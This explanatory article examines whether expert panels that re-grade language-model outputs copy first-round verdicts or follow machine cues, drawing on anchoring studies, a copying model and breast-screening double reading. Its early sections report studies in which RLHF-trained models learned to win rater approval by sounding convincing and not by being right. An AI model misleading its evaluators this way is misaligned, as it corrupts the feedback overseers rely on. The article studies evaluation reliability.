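# Do expert re-graders follow the first verdict, the model's confidence or the model's name?

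## What is an expert re-grading panel, and what can its members see?

An expert re-grading panel is a group of specialists who judge items that other people have already judged, usually to find out how often those people were wrong. Hospitals and examination boards have long used second judgements, such as the double reading of mammograms and the second marking of exam scripts. In artificial intelligence research, the items are the outputs of language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the first judges are mostly paid raters. Researchers treat the panel's labels as the truth and count a rater's label as an error when it differs. This assumes that the experts judge independently, but they may not if they can see the rater's verdict, a machine's verdict, or which system wrote the text.

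A rater might have three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage. She sees the passage, the question, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the one it chose. The argument quotes the passage and reads well, so she approves the answer. Later, an expert with no time limit reads the whole passage and marks the answer wrong. The rater's approval was a false positive, meaning that she accepted a wrong output as correct. Her judgement is the first-round verdict, and the expert is the re-grader. The expert's label becomes the gold label once researchers treat it as the truth.

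Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran nearly this experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with 35 raters for the reading task and ten students who had ten minutes to judge each computer program. They did not need a re-grading panel because groups of three to five untimed readers had already settled the answers to the reading questions, and automatic tests determined whether each program worked. Most model outputs have neither settled answers nor automatic tests, so someone has to grade them again.

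Approvals like the rater's are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, developers collect human ratings of outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: $R^*$, whether the output is really right; $R^{human}$, how raters with limited time judge it; and $R^{train}$, the automatic imitation of the raters. Training directly raises only $R^{train}$. If raters tend to believe confident prose, a model can gain reward by sounding more confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that tendency in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the authors did, and the gap widened when the answers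 were assertive.

Training can teach a model to win approval instead of being right. When Wen and colleagues used a reward model built for the reading task, the false positive rate on that task rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

To see such a change at all, researchers need a measure of correctness that does not share the raters' weaknesses. Untimed experts usually supply it, on a sample, because they cost too much to label everything. The rater's false positive rate is then

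$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{outputs the rater accepted and the expert marked wrong}}{\text{outputs the expert marked wrong}}$$

The expert's label affects both the numerator and the denominator of the error rate, so a re-grader who copies first-round verdicts changes the measured rate even if the raters' accuracy stays the same. *Thomson* (2026) includes a template for expert annotation and accordingly puts independent labelling before any discussion among the experts.

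Gold labels make the most sense when a question has a correct answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied harm ratings and found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many such ratings do not express a settled preference. If they are right, it is unclear what an expert would be correcting in those ratings.

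### Three cues on the re-grader's screen

A cue is information that appears beside an item without being part of it. A re-grader may see the first-round verdict, a machine's verdict or stated confidence, and the identity of the system that produced the output. She is blinded to a cue if she cannot see it, so "blinded" means little unless the cue is named. In the OpenAI study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors compared critiques of program code. They were blinded to whether a person or a model had written each critique, but they saw a description of the bug that an earlier worker had inserted or found. Contractors agreed with one another more when they had the description, which is a reason to show it, but agreement would also rise if they all relied on the same hint.

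Reviewers usually see the first-round verdict in a review queue, where they open each finished item with its first label still attached and approve or correct it. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time soon form an opinion of that annotator, and may then overlook bad labels or judge acceptable ones too harshly. Deleting the label does not always hide the verdict, because a reviewer who knows that the queue holds only items a rater called flawless can infer the verdict on each one.

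The most direct way to show re-graders a machine's verdict is to pre-fill their form with it. When McAleese and colleagues had contractors write critiques with a model's help, the form already contained the model's comments. Contractors often deleted these comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. Agreeing with a pre-filled form also takes no typing, whereas correcting it does. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on people who check machine-made labels, starts from the hypothesis that people make fewer corrections when each one takes more work. The form can also include a confidence figure. An assertive tone is part of the answer itself, so no software setting can hide it from re-graders.

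Panel members can learn the system's name from file names, column headings and interface labels that nobody removed. The style of the text can also reveal it. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) gave annotators records without the label that identified the system's configuration, but acknowledges that they might still have guessed it from the look of a reply. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of five chat models. It identified the source of new texts correctly 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In a similar test with four smaller models, instructing them to write plain text without formatting lowered the accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. The classifier could also tell the raw version of one model from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, and that comparison is close to the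 before-and-after one in studies of RLHF. However, the classifier had extensive training, and human graders may do much worse.

Hiding all three cues is feasible. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), AI researchers checked an automatic judge's work without seeing the model's name or the judge's label or reasons.

### Anchoring, automation bias and deference

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting from an initial value, and that they typically adjust too little. Their estimates are therefore biased towards the initial value, an effect Tversky and Kahneman named anchoring. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage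 itself. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. One can measure its strength by dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors, which gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36, on a scale where 0 means the anchor has no effect and 1 means estimates shift by as much as the anchor does.

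Few people know much about the membership of the United Nations, so the experiment doesn't show how experts behave in their own field. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes a 1987 study in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested estate agents in Tucson, Arizona. Each agent received a ten-page packet of the usual information about a house and had twenty minutes to tour it. The packets for a house differed only in the listing price, which the experimenters set above or below the official appraisal. For a house appraised at $135,000, the agents' mean estimates were as follows.

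| Listing price in the packet | Agents' appraised value | Agents' recommended selling price |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 |

The lowest and highest listing prices differed by $30,000 and the mean appraisals by $14,550, which gives an index of about 0.49. Appraisals changed mostly between the two lowest listing prices and hardly at all above them. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations, so asking re-graders whether a cue influenced them is a poor test of whether it did. A later experiment with agents and students, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 0.67 for the agents.

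Professionals do not always anchor on a first score. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) gave 108 computer science researchers a mock paper to review. One group first saw a graph with a misleadingly weak result, scored the paper, then saw the correct graph and could revise their scores. Their first scores were lower than those of reviewers who had seen the correct graph from the start, but after revision the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. A trial of that size could miss a small effect. It also tested the influence of reviewers' own earlier scores, whereas a re-grader sees someone else's.

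The term "anchoring" also doesn't quite fit re-grading, because Tversky and Kahneman described it for numerical estimates, and a grader's verdict is often just right or wrong. But the effect is probably not confined to numbers, since Plous cites work in which randomly assigned essays shifted people's opinions about an arms control treaty.

Two other tendencies produce the same visible result as anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Deference to a colleague is going along with a person because of their standing or expertise, or because disagreeing is awkward. Both depend on who or what made the suggestion, whereas even a random number can anchor. An experimenter can separate the three effects by keeping the verdict the same and changing its stated source. Most studies do not do this, and use "anchoring" loosely for any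 pull towards a suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for instance, uses the term to describe crowdworkers following a language model's suggestions, and leaves open whether domain experts would follow them less.

Liu and colleagues review mixed evidence on deference. In one experiment, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from other reviewers, who were fictitious. A randomised trial at a machine learning conference found no herding in reviewers' discussions.

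### Swayed or informed

Unlike a number from a spun wheel, a listing price can reflect what the seller knows about the house, so an appraiser who sees a high price has some reason to look again for whatever might justify it. Similarly, in every comparison between blinded and unblinded re-graders, an expert who agrees with a verdict after seeing it may have learned something from it rather than simply followed it.

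McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless" and had a critic model look for problems. When the model claimed to find one, contractors graded the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, they said the model had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The critiques may have pointed to real errors that people miss on their own. Contractors may also have accepted some errors that did not exist, since the critic model sometimes invented bugs. And the contractors with critiques saw only answers that the model had flagged, which should have contained more errors to begin with. All three may have contributed to the difference, and we cannot tell from the two percentages how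 much each did.

The problem is more serious when the re-graded labels are then treated as the truth. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined summaries on which the original human label and two language models did not all agree. The two adjudicators, who were also co-authors, saw the original label together with each model's reasons and the exact words it had flagged. When both models contradicted the original label, the final verdict matched the models' in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that models catch subtle errors that annotators overlook. They may be right, but they also acknowledge that seeing the reasons can influence adjudicators, and no adjudicator worked without them. The tie-break also favored the models. If the adjudicators remained divided, the majority of five labels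 decided the verdict, and two of those labels came from the models, so the models always won when they agreed with each other.

An expert re-grader can check the reasons in a critique. If it claims that a function fails on an empty list, for example, she can run the function on one. A bare verdict gives her nothing to check, but following it can still be rational. Suppose she has read an answer and thinks it 60% likely to be wrong. She then sees that the first rater approved it, and she knows that such raters are right 70% of the time, on good and bad answers alike. If the rater's errors are independent of her own, her 60 to 40 odds that the answer is wrong are multiplied by 0.3/0.7, and the probability drops to about 39%, so she labels the answer correct. That is a sound judgment about the answer, but it is useless as a check on the rater, because the rater's own verdict settled the label.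 Raters are also often less accurate than 70%. On the reading task in Wen and colleagues' study, they were wrong between 40.8% and 58.5% of the time, depending on the model, so an expert who followed them would have learned almost nothing.

One way to test whether a cue sways experts, apart from anything it tells them, is to show them a cue that carries no information. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, asked 12,041 researchers to rate papers on a scale from 1 to 100. Some saw the paper's real citation count and others a random access code, and both groups first had to say whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than that number. The random code had a small but statistically significant effect on the ratings, while the citation count, which could have been informative, had almost none. In an earlier study by the same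 team, respondents had only typed the code in, and it had made no difference. The team had suspected that people need to engage with a number before it affects their ratings. If they were right, a form that asks an expert whether she agrees with the first verdict is a poor design, because she has to engage with the verdict to answer. But real verdicts, unlike random codes, can be informative, so judging whether an expert was right to follow one requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a biopsy, a unit test or an error that the experimenters planted.

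## Why does it matter if a re-grader copies the first verdict?

When a re-grader repeats the first verdict, researchers count no error against the first rater, even if that verdict was wrong. Copying therefore makes the first rater look more accurate than an independent panel would have found.

### The copying model

Suppose a rater has judged a set of outputs as right or wrong, and let $e$ be the share of her verdicts that are wrong. An expert who is blinded to those verdicts judges the same outputs. She overturns a wrong verdict with probability $d$ and, by mistake, a right one with probability $s$. The wrong verdicts she overturns make up $ed$ of all outputs, and the right ones make up $(1-e)s$. The panel therefore reports an error rate of

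$$m = ed + (1-e)s$$

Now let the expert see the verdicts. The simplest assumption is that she repeats the verdict on a share $a$ of the outputs, the copying share, and judges the rest exactly as she would have judged them blinded. A copied verdict never produces a disagreement, so the reported rate becomes

$$m_a = (1-a)\,[ed + (1-e)s]$$

In an invented example with $e = 0.20$, $d = 0.80$ and $s = 0.05$, 20 of every 100 verdicts are wrong, and the blinded expert overturns 16 of them. She also overturns 4 of the 80 right ones, so the panel reports an error rate of 20%. This matches the true rate only because the four errors she missed happen to equal the four correct verdicts she overturned. If she sees the verdicts and copies 30% of them, the panel reports 14%.

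A researcher who knew $d$ and $s$ could normally correct for the expert's own mistakes by rearranging the first formula to $e = (m-s)/(d-s)$. But if he puts in the 14% for $m$ without knowing about the copying, he gets 12%, which is even further from the truth.

Studies of training usually compare two models, or one model before and after training. Suppose raters misjudge 40% of a second model's outputs, and $d$ and $s$ are the same as before. A blinded panel then reports $0.40 \times 0.80 + 0.60 \times 0.05$, or 35%.

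| | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of wrong verdicts | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Blinded panel | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Copying share 0.3 for both models | 14% | 24.5% | 10.5 points |
| Copying share 0.3 for the first, 0.5 for the second | 14% | 17.5% | 3.5 points |

If experts copy the first verdict equally often for both models, the gap in rater errors found shrinks but the ratio stays the same. The panel still finds 1.75 times as many errors on the second model's outputs, so a study that reports relative change would be unaffected. Unequal copying distorts the ratio as well. Experts might copy more often on the second model's outputs because its answers are more convincing, which makes a first rater's approval easier to accept. If the copying share for the second model rose above 0.6, the panel would report fewer rater errors for that model than for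 the first, even though raters misjudge its outputs more often.

Blinding the expert to the verdict removes only the copying. Convincing answers may also fool her directly, which lowers $d$ even on a panel that has seen no verdicts.

The false positive rate also falls, but by a different factor, because copying also changes its denominator, the total number of outputs the expert marks as wrong. Suppose a rater approves 70 outputs and rejects 30, and a blinded expert marks 20 of the approved outputs and 25 of the rejected ones as wrong. The rater's false positive rate is 20/45, or 44%. With a copying share of 0.3, the expert marks an average of 14 approved outputs as wrong. She also copies the rejection for 30% of the five rejected outputs she would have approved, so she marks an average of 26.5 rejected outputs as wrong. The rate falls to 14/40.5, or 35%.

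The model's weakest point is probably its assumption that the expert copies right and wrong verdicts equally often. Suppose instead that she rechecks her work whenever she is about to overturn a verdict. She might catch all four of her own mistakes in the first example and still overturn the 16 wrong verdicts. The panel would report 16% disagreement, which looks like a copying share of 0.2, but every label that differed from the one she would have given on her own would be better. Or she might copy half of the wrong verdicts and none of the right ones. The panel would then report 12% disagreement, and every label that differed would be worse. Disagreement rates alone cannot separate these cases.

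### How to estimate the copying share

Researchers can estimate $a$ by assigning outputs at random to blinded and unblinded re-graders and counting how often each group disagrees with the first verdict:

$$\hat{a} = 1 - \frac{\text{unblinded disagreement rate}}{\text{blinded disagreement rate}}$$

Random assignment gives both groups the same $e$, $d$ and $s$ on average, so these cancel and don't need to be known. Disagreement rates of 14% and 20% give $1 - 0.14/0.20 = 0.3$. The estimate is imprecise in small samples. With 500 outputs in each group, the 95% interval around 0.3 runs from about 0.07 to 0.47. The estimate can also be negative if seeing the verdict makes experts look harder for faults.

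Without random assignment, the ratio also depends on which outputs each group received, as in McAleese and colleagues' comparison of contractors with and without critiques. A study that compares models should also estimate $a$ separately for each model, because a pooled estimate would hide differences in copying between models, which are the most harmful.

### Marks on a scale

An examiner who sees a first mark of 60 and would have given 70 herself need not choose between them. She may settle on 67. The partial-adjustment model describes this as a weighted average,

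$$y = wx + (1-w)z$$

where $x$ is the first mark, $z$ is the mark she would have given blinded, $y$ is the mark she gives, and $w$ is the weight on the first mark, here 0.3. Subtracting $x$ from both sides gives $y - x = (1-w)(z-x)$, so every difference between the two examiners shrinks by the same proportion.

Partial adjustment with $w = 0.3$ and copying with $a = 0.3$ both reduce the average size of the difference by 30%. The anchoring index from the wheel-of-fortune experiment can't distinguish the models either, because it estimates $w$ under partial adjustment and $a$ under copying. The pattern of differences can distinguish them, because copying produces many identical marks and leaves the other differences at full size, whereas partial adjustment produces few identical marks and many small differences. If the blinded differences average zero, partial adjustment reduces their standard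 deviation by 30%, but copying multiplies it by $\sqrt{1-a}$, a reduction of only about 16%.

Copying can suppress any reversal, while partial adjustment suppresses reversals in close cases. If the pass mark is 65 and the first mark was 60, an expert who would have given 70 gives 67 under partial adjustment, and the candidate still passes. An expert who would have given 66 gives 64.2, and the candidate fails.

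### Label accuracy and inflated agreement

Copying affects the labels themselves as well as the error rate. If the first verdict is right with probability $p$ and the expert's own judgement with probability $q$, a single unblinded label is right with probability

$$ap + (1-a)q$$

In the first example, $p$ is 0.80, and $q$ is the share of all verdicts that are wrong and that she overturns, plus the share that are right and that she leaves alone, $0.16 + 0.76 = 0.92$. Copying 30% of the verdicts lowers the accuracy of her labels to 88.4%. For the second model, $p$ is 0.60 and $q$ is 0.89, so if half the verdicts are copied, only 74.5% of the gold labels are right.

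When $p$ and $q$ are equal, the formula gives the same accuracy for any $a$, but copying still does harm because it makes the rater and the expert more likely to be wrong together. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, they err independently when the expert is blinded, half of the outputs are correct, and both make mistakes equally often on correct and incorrect outputs. Without copying, they agree on 68% of the outputs, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. With a copying share of 0.3, they agree on 77.6% and are both wrong on 8.8%. The correlation between their errors rises from zero to 0.3, which equals the copying share.

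Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected from graders who use each label as often as these two do, but at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. In this example $P_e$ is 0.5, so kappa is 0.36 for the blinded expert and 0.55 for the unblinded one. In general, if copying does not change how often the expert uses each label, it raises kappa from $\kappa$ to $a + (1-a)\kappa$. The expert is still right 80% of the time, so the higher kappa does not mean better labels. Of the labels on which she and the rater agree, 11.3% are now wrong, up from 5.9%.

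Adding experts does not fix copying if they all see the same first verdict. Three blinded experts who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, give a correct majority label 89.6% of the time. If each of them copies the first verdict on 30% of outputs, that figure falls only slightly, to 87.5%. But the panel exists to find the first rater's errors, and the majority now corrects 59% of them instead of 90%.

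Copying can also bring the reported error rate closer to the truth by accident. In the same example, the rater is wrong on 20% of outputs, but a single blinded expert disagrees with the rater on 32%, because the expert's own mistakes count against the rater. With copying, the figure falls to 22.4%. The expert is no better at finding errors, and the researcher can't know that the copying happened to offset the expert's mistakes.

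### Review bias in studies of medical tests

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call a version of this problem review bias. They compare the test under study, the index test, with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. A pathologist who knows that a scan was positive may read a doubtful biopsy as cancer, which makes the scan look more accurate than it is. Similarly, an expert re-grader who knows the rater's verdict may agree with it in a doubtful case, which makes the rater look too accurate.

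*QUADAS-2*, by Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, is a tool for judging such studies in four domains: patient selection, index test, reference standard, and flow and timing. One question on the *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* is whether assessors interpreted the reference standard without knowing the results of the index test. Another is whether whoever read the index test did so without knowing the reference result. A re-grading panel that sees the first labels in its review queue would fail the first of these questions. In the tool's successor, *Quadas-3* (2026), reviewers also describe an ideal test accuracy trial and assess each accuracy estimate separately. Separate assessments would suit a paper whose experts were blinded for only some of its error rates.

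STARD 2015, a list of 30 items that authors should report about a test accuracy study, also covers blinding. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* describes item 13 as being about whether test readers were masked, or blinded. The item also includes whether the assessors of the reference standard had the index results. Authors often leave this out. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies evaluating the performance*, a review of combined rapid tests for HIV and syphilis, found poor reporting on this point, and its reviewers rated the risk of bias as unclear where a study did not mention blinding.

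The size of review bias is less certain than its mechanism. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) compared 184 studies of 218 tests and concluded that flawed methods may lead researchers to overestimate accuracy. They singled out unrepresentative patients and different reference standards within a study, rather than unblinded reading. A later review, *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), found limited evidence on review bias and none on incorporation bias, which arises when the test being evaluated forms part of the reference standard. The tie-break in Atasoy and colleagues' study of summaries has incorporation bias, because the models' labels counted towards the verdicts used to judge them.

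Higher accuracy in unblinded studies would be hard to interpret. A team that lets its pathologist see the scan may also choose its patients differently, so comparing its results with another team's does not isolate the effect of blinding. A better study would have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients.

### Unblinded assessors in clinical trials

Some clinical trials include that comparison, though with a different cue. An outcome assessor decides, for example, whether a patient's wound has healed. An unblinded assessor knows which treatment the patient received, which is more like knowing which system wrote an answer than like seeing another grader's verdict. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, pooled 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome.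 They excluded trials whose assessors had access to each other's results, so copying cannot explain what they found.

For each trial, the researchers calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure in the new-treatment group divided by the odds in the control group. They then divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors'. A result below 1 means that unblinded assessors made the new treatment look better. The pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36% lower on average. Results for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in some trials the unblinded assessors made the new treatment look worse.

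In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, yet reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that a comparison between two groups is sound, since a few errors in the same direction can change the result. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among patients on the new treatment, and 18% fewer among the controls. They were lenient towards both groups but more lenient towards the new treatment, which biased the comparison, much as unequal copying shares do in the example with two models.

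Graded outcomes gave a similar result. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), the same team pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients and found that unblinded assessors shifted the estimated effect in the new treatment's favour by 0.23 standard deviations. That exaggerated the effect by 68%, though the interval ran from 14% to 230%.

Comparisons between different trials have mostly found no evidence that blinding changes the results. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, examined meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials of the same question. For subjective outcomes judged by observers, it had 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses. The ratio of odds ratios, where 1 means no average difference between blinded and unblinded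 trials, was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), with no clear trend as the outcomes became more subjective. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) had also reported 1.01 after pooling four earlier studies of this type, which mixed objective and subjective outcomes. For the harms of medication, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials.

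Moustgaard and colleagues did not expect their result and did not recommend giving up blinding. They point out that trials without blinding may differ in other ways. For instance, a trial run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find a smaller benefit because patients take the treatment less reliably. That smaller benefit would hide exaggeration by the trial's assessors. Misclassifying trials as blinded or unblinded would also push the ratio towards 1.

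Trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors avoid most of these problems, but they are rare and may not be typical. The two bodies of evidence also conflict less than their averages suggest. Hróbjartsson and colleagues' interval and the MetaBLIND interval both include a ratio of about 0.9, which would mean that unblinded assessors exaggerate the odds ratio by roughly 10%.

The trials with both kinds of assessor are the closer model for re-grading, since researchers can easily have the same outputs judged with and without a cue. But the trials' figures do not carry over, because unblinded assessors in a trial often treat the patients themselves and may hope the new treatment works, while an outside expert may not care which model wins. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor even for other trials, because assessors' predispositions vary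 unpredictably from one trial to the next.

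## What happens in breast screening when the second reader sees the first reader's decision?

In breast screening, two trained readers usually judge the same images. Some programmes hide the first reader's decision from the second and others show it, so researchers can compare blinded and unblinded experts doing their ordinary work. Unblinded readers see a colleague's bare verdict, much like a rater's label in a review queue. Researchers can also check whether a second reader was right to agree, because doctors later learn which women had cancer.

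### Double reading and its measures

Each reader examines a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decides whether to recall her for more images, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. If the two readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman. Others use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group decides. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) points out that an arbitrator cannot find cancers that both readers missed, but can reduce unnecessary recalls.

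The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* uses it to judge how well a service picks out true cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screen is due. The European Commission's *European Quality Assurance Scheme for Breast Cancer Services* (2025) combines interval cancers with those found at screening to measure sensitivity:

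$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

Some tumours only become visible between screens, so an interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake. The European scheme therefore has a separate measure for interval cancers that were already visible on the earlier mammogram.

A second reader is useful only if she sometimes disagrees with the first. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screens in the south of the Netherlands, where the programme recalled a woman if either reader recommended it. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The blinded second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, which raised the number of cancers detected by 13%. Only 13% of these extra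 recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls. The extra invasive cancers were more often low-grade than those the first readers found, and some might never have harmed the woman.

Disagreements matter in Norway too, where readers score each mammogram independently and discuss any suspicious score at a consensus meeting. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers just over a million screenings. The two readers disagreed on 5.3% of them, and these included 23.6% of all the cancers found at screening. If the second readers had copied the first readers' decisions, the programme could have missed many of these cancers.

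### The Dutch study

Dutch programmes found it hard to hide the first reader's decision when they used film, but digital systems made it simple. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes second readers of film mammograms who tried not to look at the first reader's report before deciding, because full blinding was too complex in daily practice.

From July 2009 to July 2011, a screening region in the south of the Netherlands switched between blinded and unblinded double reading every month. Radiologists read 44,491 screens blinded and 42,996 unblinded, and the researchers followed the women for two years. As in Coolen and colleagues' later study, the programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* and found no other study that directly compared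 blinded and unblinded second readers in a screening programme.

Blinded reading led to more recalls than unblinded reading (3.3% of women against 2.8%) and higher sensitivity (83% against 76%). There were 1.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women after blinded reading and 2.1 after unblinded reading. Screening also found more cancers with blinded reading, 7.4 per 1,000 women against 6.5, but that difference was not statistically significant.

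The extra recalls raised the false positive rate, here the share of all screened women who were recalled but had no cancer, from 2.2% to 2.6%. Per 1,000 screens, biopsies that found no cancer rose from 1.4 to 2.6 when guided by ultrasound and from 4.7 to 5.9 when guided by X-ray. The positive predictive value barely changed, so the extra recalls were about as likely to reveal a cancer as the others. The researchers concluded that the higher sensitivity justified the additional false positives and biopsies, and recommended blinding.

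Alternating by month is not quite random assignment, and the readers knew which system was in use. But alternating meant the same programme served both groups of women in the same two years, so differences between hospitals or populations are unlikely to explain the result.

### The English cohort

Cooper and colleagues studied a much larger group, 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres, but they did not control which second readers were blinded. Their data came from a trial that tested the order in which readers viewed the images. Second readers were blinded for 34% of the women. In a blinded session, the software displayed "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. All the centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

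When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 33.0% of the time if they could see that decision and 38.6% of the time if they could not. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference. For women in this group attending their first screen, Cooper and colleagues' statistical model put the second readers' recall rate at 2.32% when they could see the decision and 2.33% when they could not.

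Using the formula from the previous section, the copying share among the first readers' recalls is

$$\hat{a} = 1 - \frac{33.0}{38.6} \approx 0.15$$

The copying share is about zero for decisions not to recall, so the simple copying model's single share for both kinds of verdict does not fit. If second readers had copied 15% of these decisions, they would have recalled about 2.0% of the women the first reader had decided not to recall, which is below the model's 95% interval for unblinded readers (2.15% to 2.50%).

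Pooling the two kinds of verdict would have hidden most of the effect. Across all women, the readers disagreed on 3.57% of blinded screens and 3.37% of unblinded ones, a copying share of only 0.06. Researchers estimating copying on a re-grading panel should therefore calculate it separately for outputs the first rater accepted and those they rejected.

One possible reason for the asymmetry is that first readers recall only about one woman in twenty. Second readers expect to see "no recall" and learn little from it, but a recall is unusual and may make them look again. Cooper and colleagues did not measure how the readers used the first decision, so they could not tell whether second readers who agreed with a recall had found the abnormality themselves or had followed the first reader.

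### How reliable is the 15% estimate?

The sample is large enough that chance adds little uncertainty. If the women's results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the copying share is about 0.13 to 0.16. The greater uncertainty is whether the blinded and unblinded groups were comparable. Fourteen centres blinded nearly all their second readers, 23 blinded almost none, and only six had a substantial mixture. The centres chose their own practice, and those that chose blinding may have differed in other ways.

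First readers' recall rates suggest that the centres differed in ways other than blinding. The first reader decides before the second, so blinding the second reader should not directly affect her decision. Yet first readers recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when the second reader was not. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision, or that regular independent reading may train them. The centres may also have differed in their readers' experience or in the populations they served.

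The direction of this bias is unclear. In Cooper and colleagues' counts, 15.8% of the first readers' recalls were cancers when the second reader was blinded, and 14.5% when the second reader was not. The blinded readers were therefore judging slightly better recalls and should have had more reason to agree with them, which would make the copying share too low. But centres that chose blinding might also have had stricter second readers, who would reject more recalls whether or not they saw the first reader's decision, and that would make the share too high. Stricter readers should also have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had passed, however, and the blinded readers did not.

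The six mixed centres allow a fairer comparison because comparing sessions within them removes many of the differences between centres. Among their 179,573 women, the odds of recall after arbitration were 12% lower when the second reader was blinded, close to the 13% that Cooper and colleagues found in the full data for previously screened women of average age. Differences between centres are therefore less likely to explain the whole effect on recall. However, even these centres did not assign blinding at random, because the first reader chose whether a session was blinded and the second reader could change the setting.

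Cooper and colleagues found only mixed evidence that readers rely more on a colleague when the images are hard to read. Blinding tended to affect recall more among younger women, whose denser breast tissue is harder to read, but less at a woman's first screen, even though the reader has no earlier images for comparison.

### Why did blinding raise recall in one country and lower it in the other?

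After arbitration, the English centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Blinding was associated with fewer recalls in England but more in the Netherlands.

| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, unblinded | England, blinded | England, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 3.96% | 4.16% |
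| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The Dutch sensitivity figures are based on two years of follow-up and the English ones on three. In England, the difference in positive predictive value was statistically significant, but the differences in cancer detection and sensitivity were not. Cooper and colleagues estimated an 83% probability that blinding was associated with higher cancer detection, which is not conclusive.

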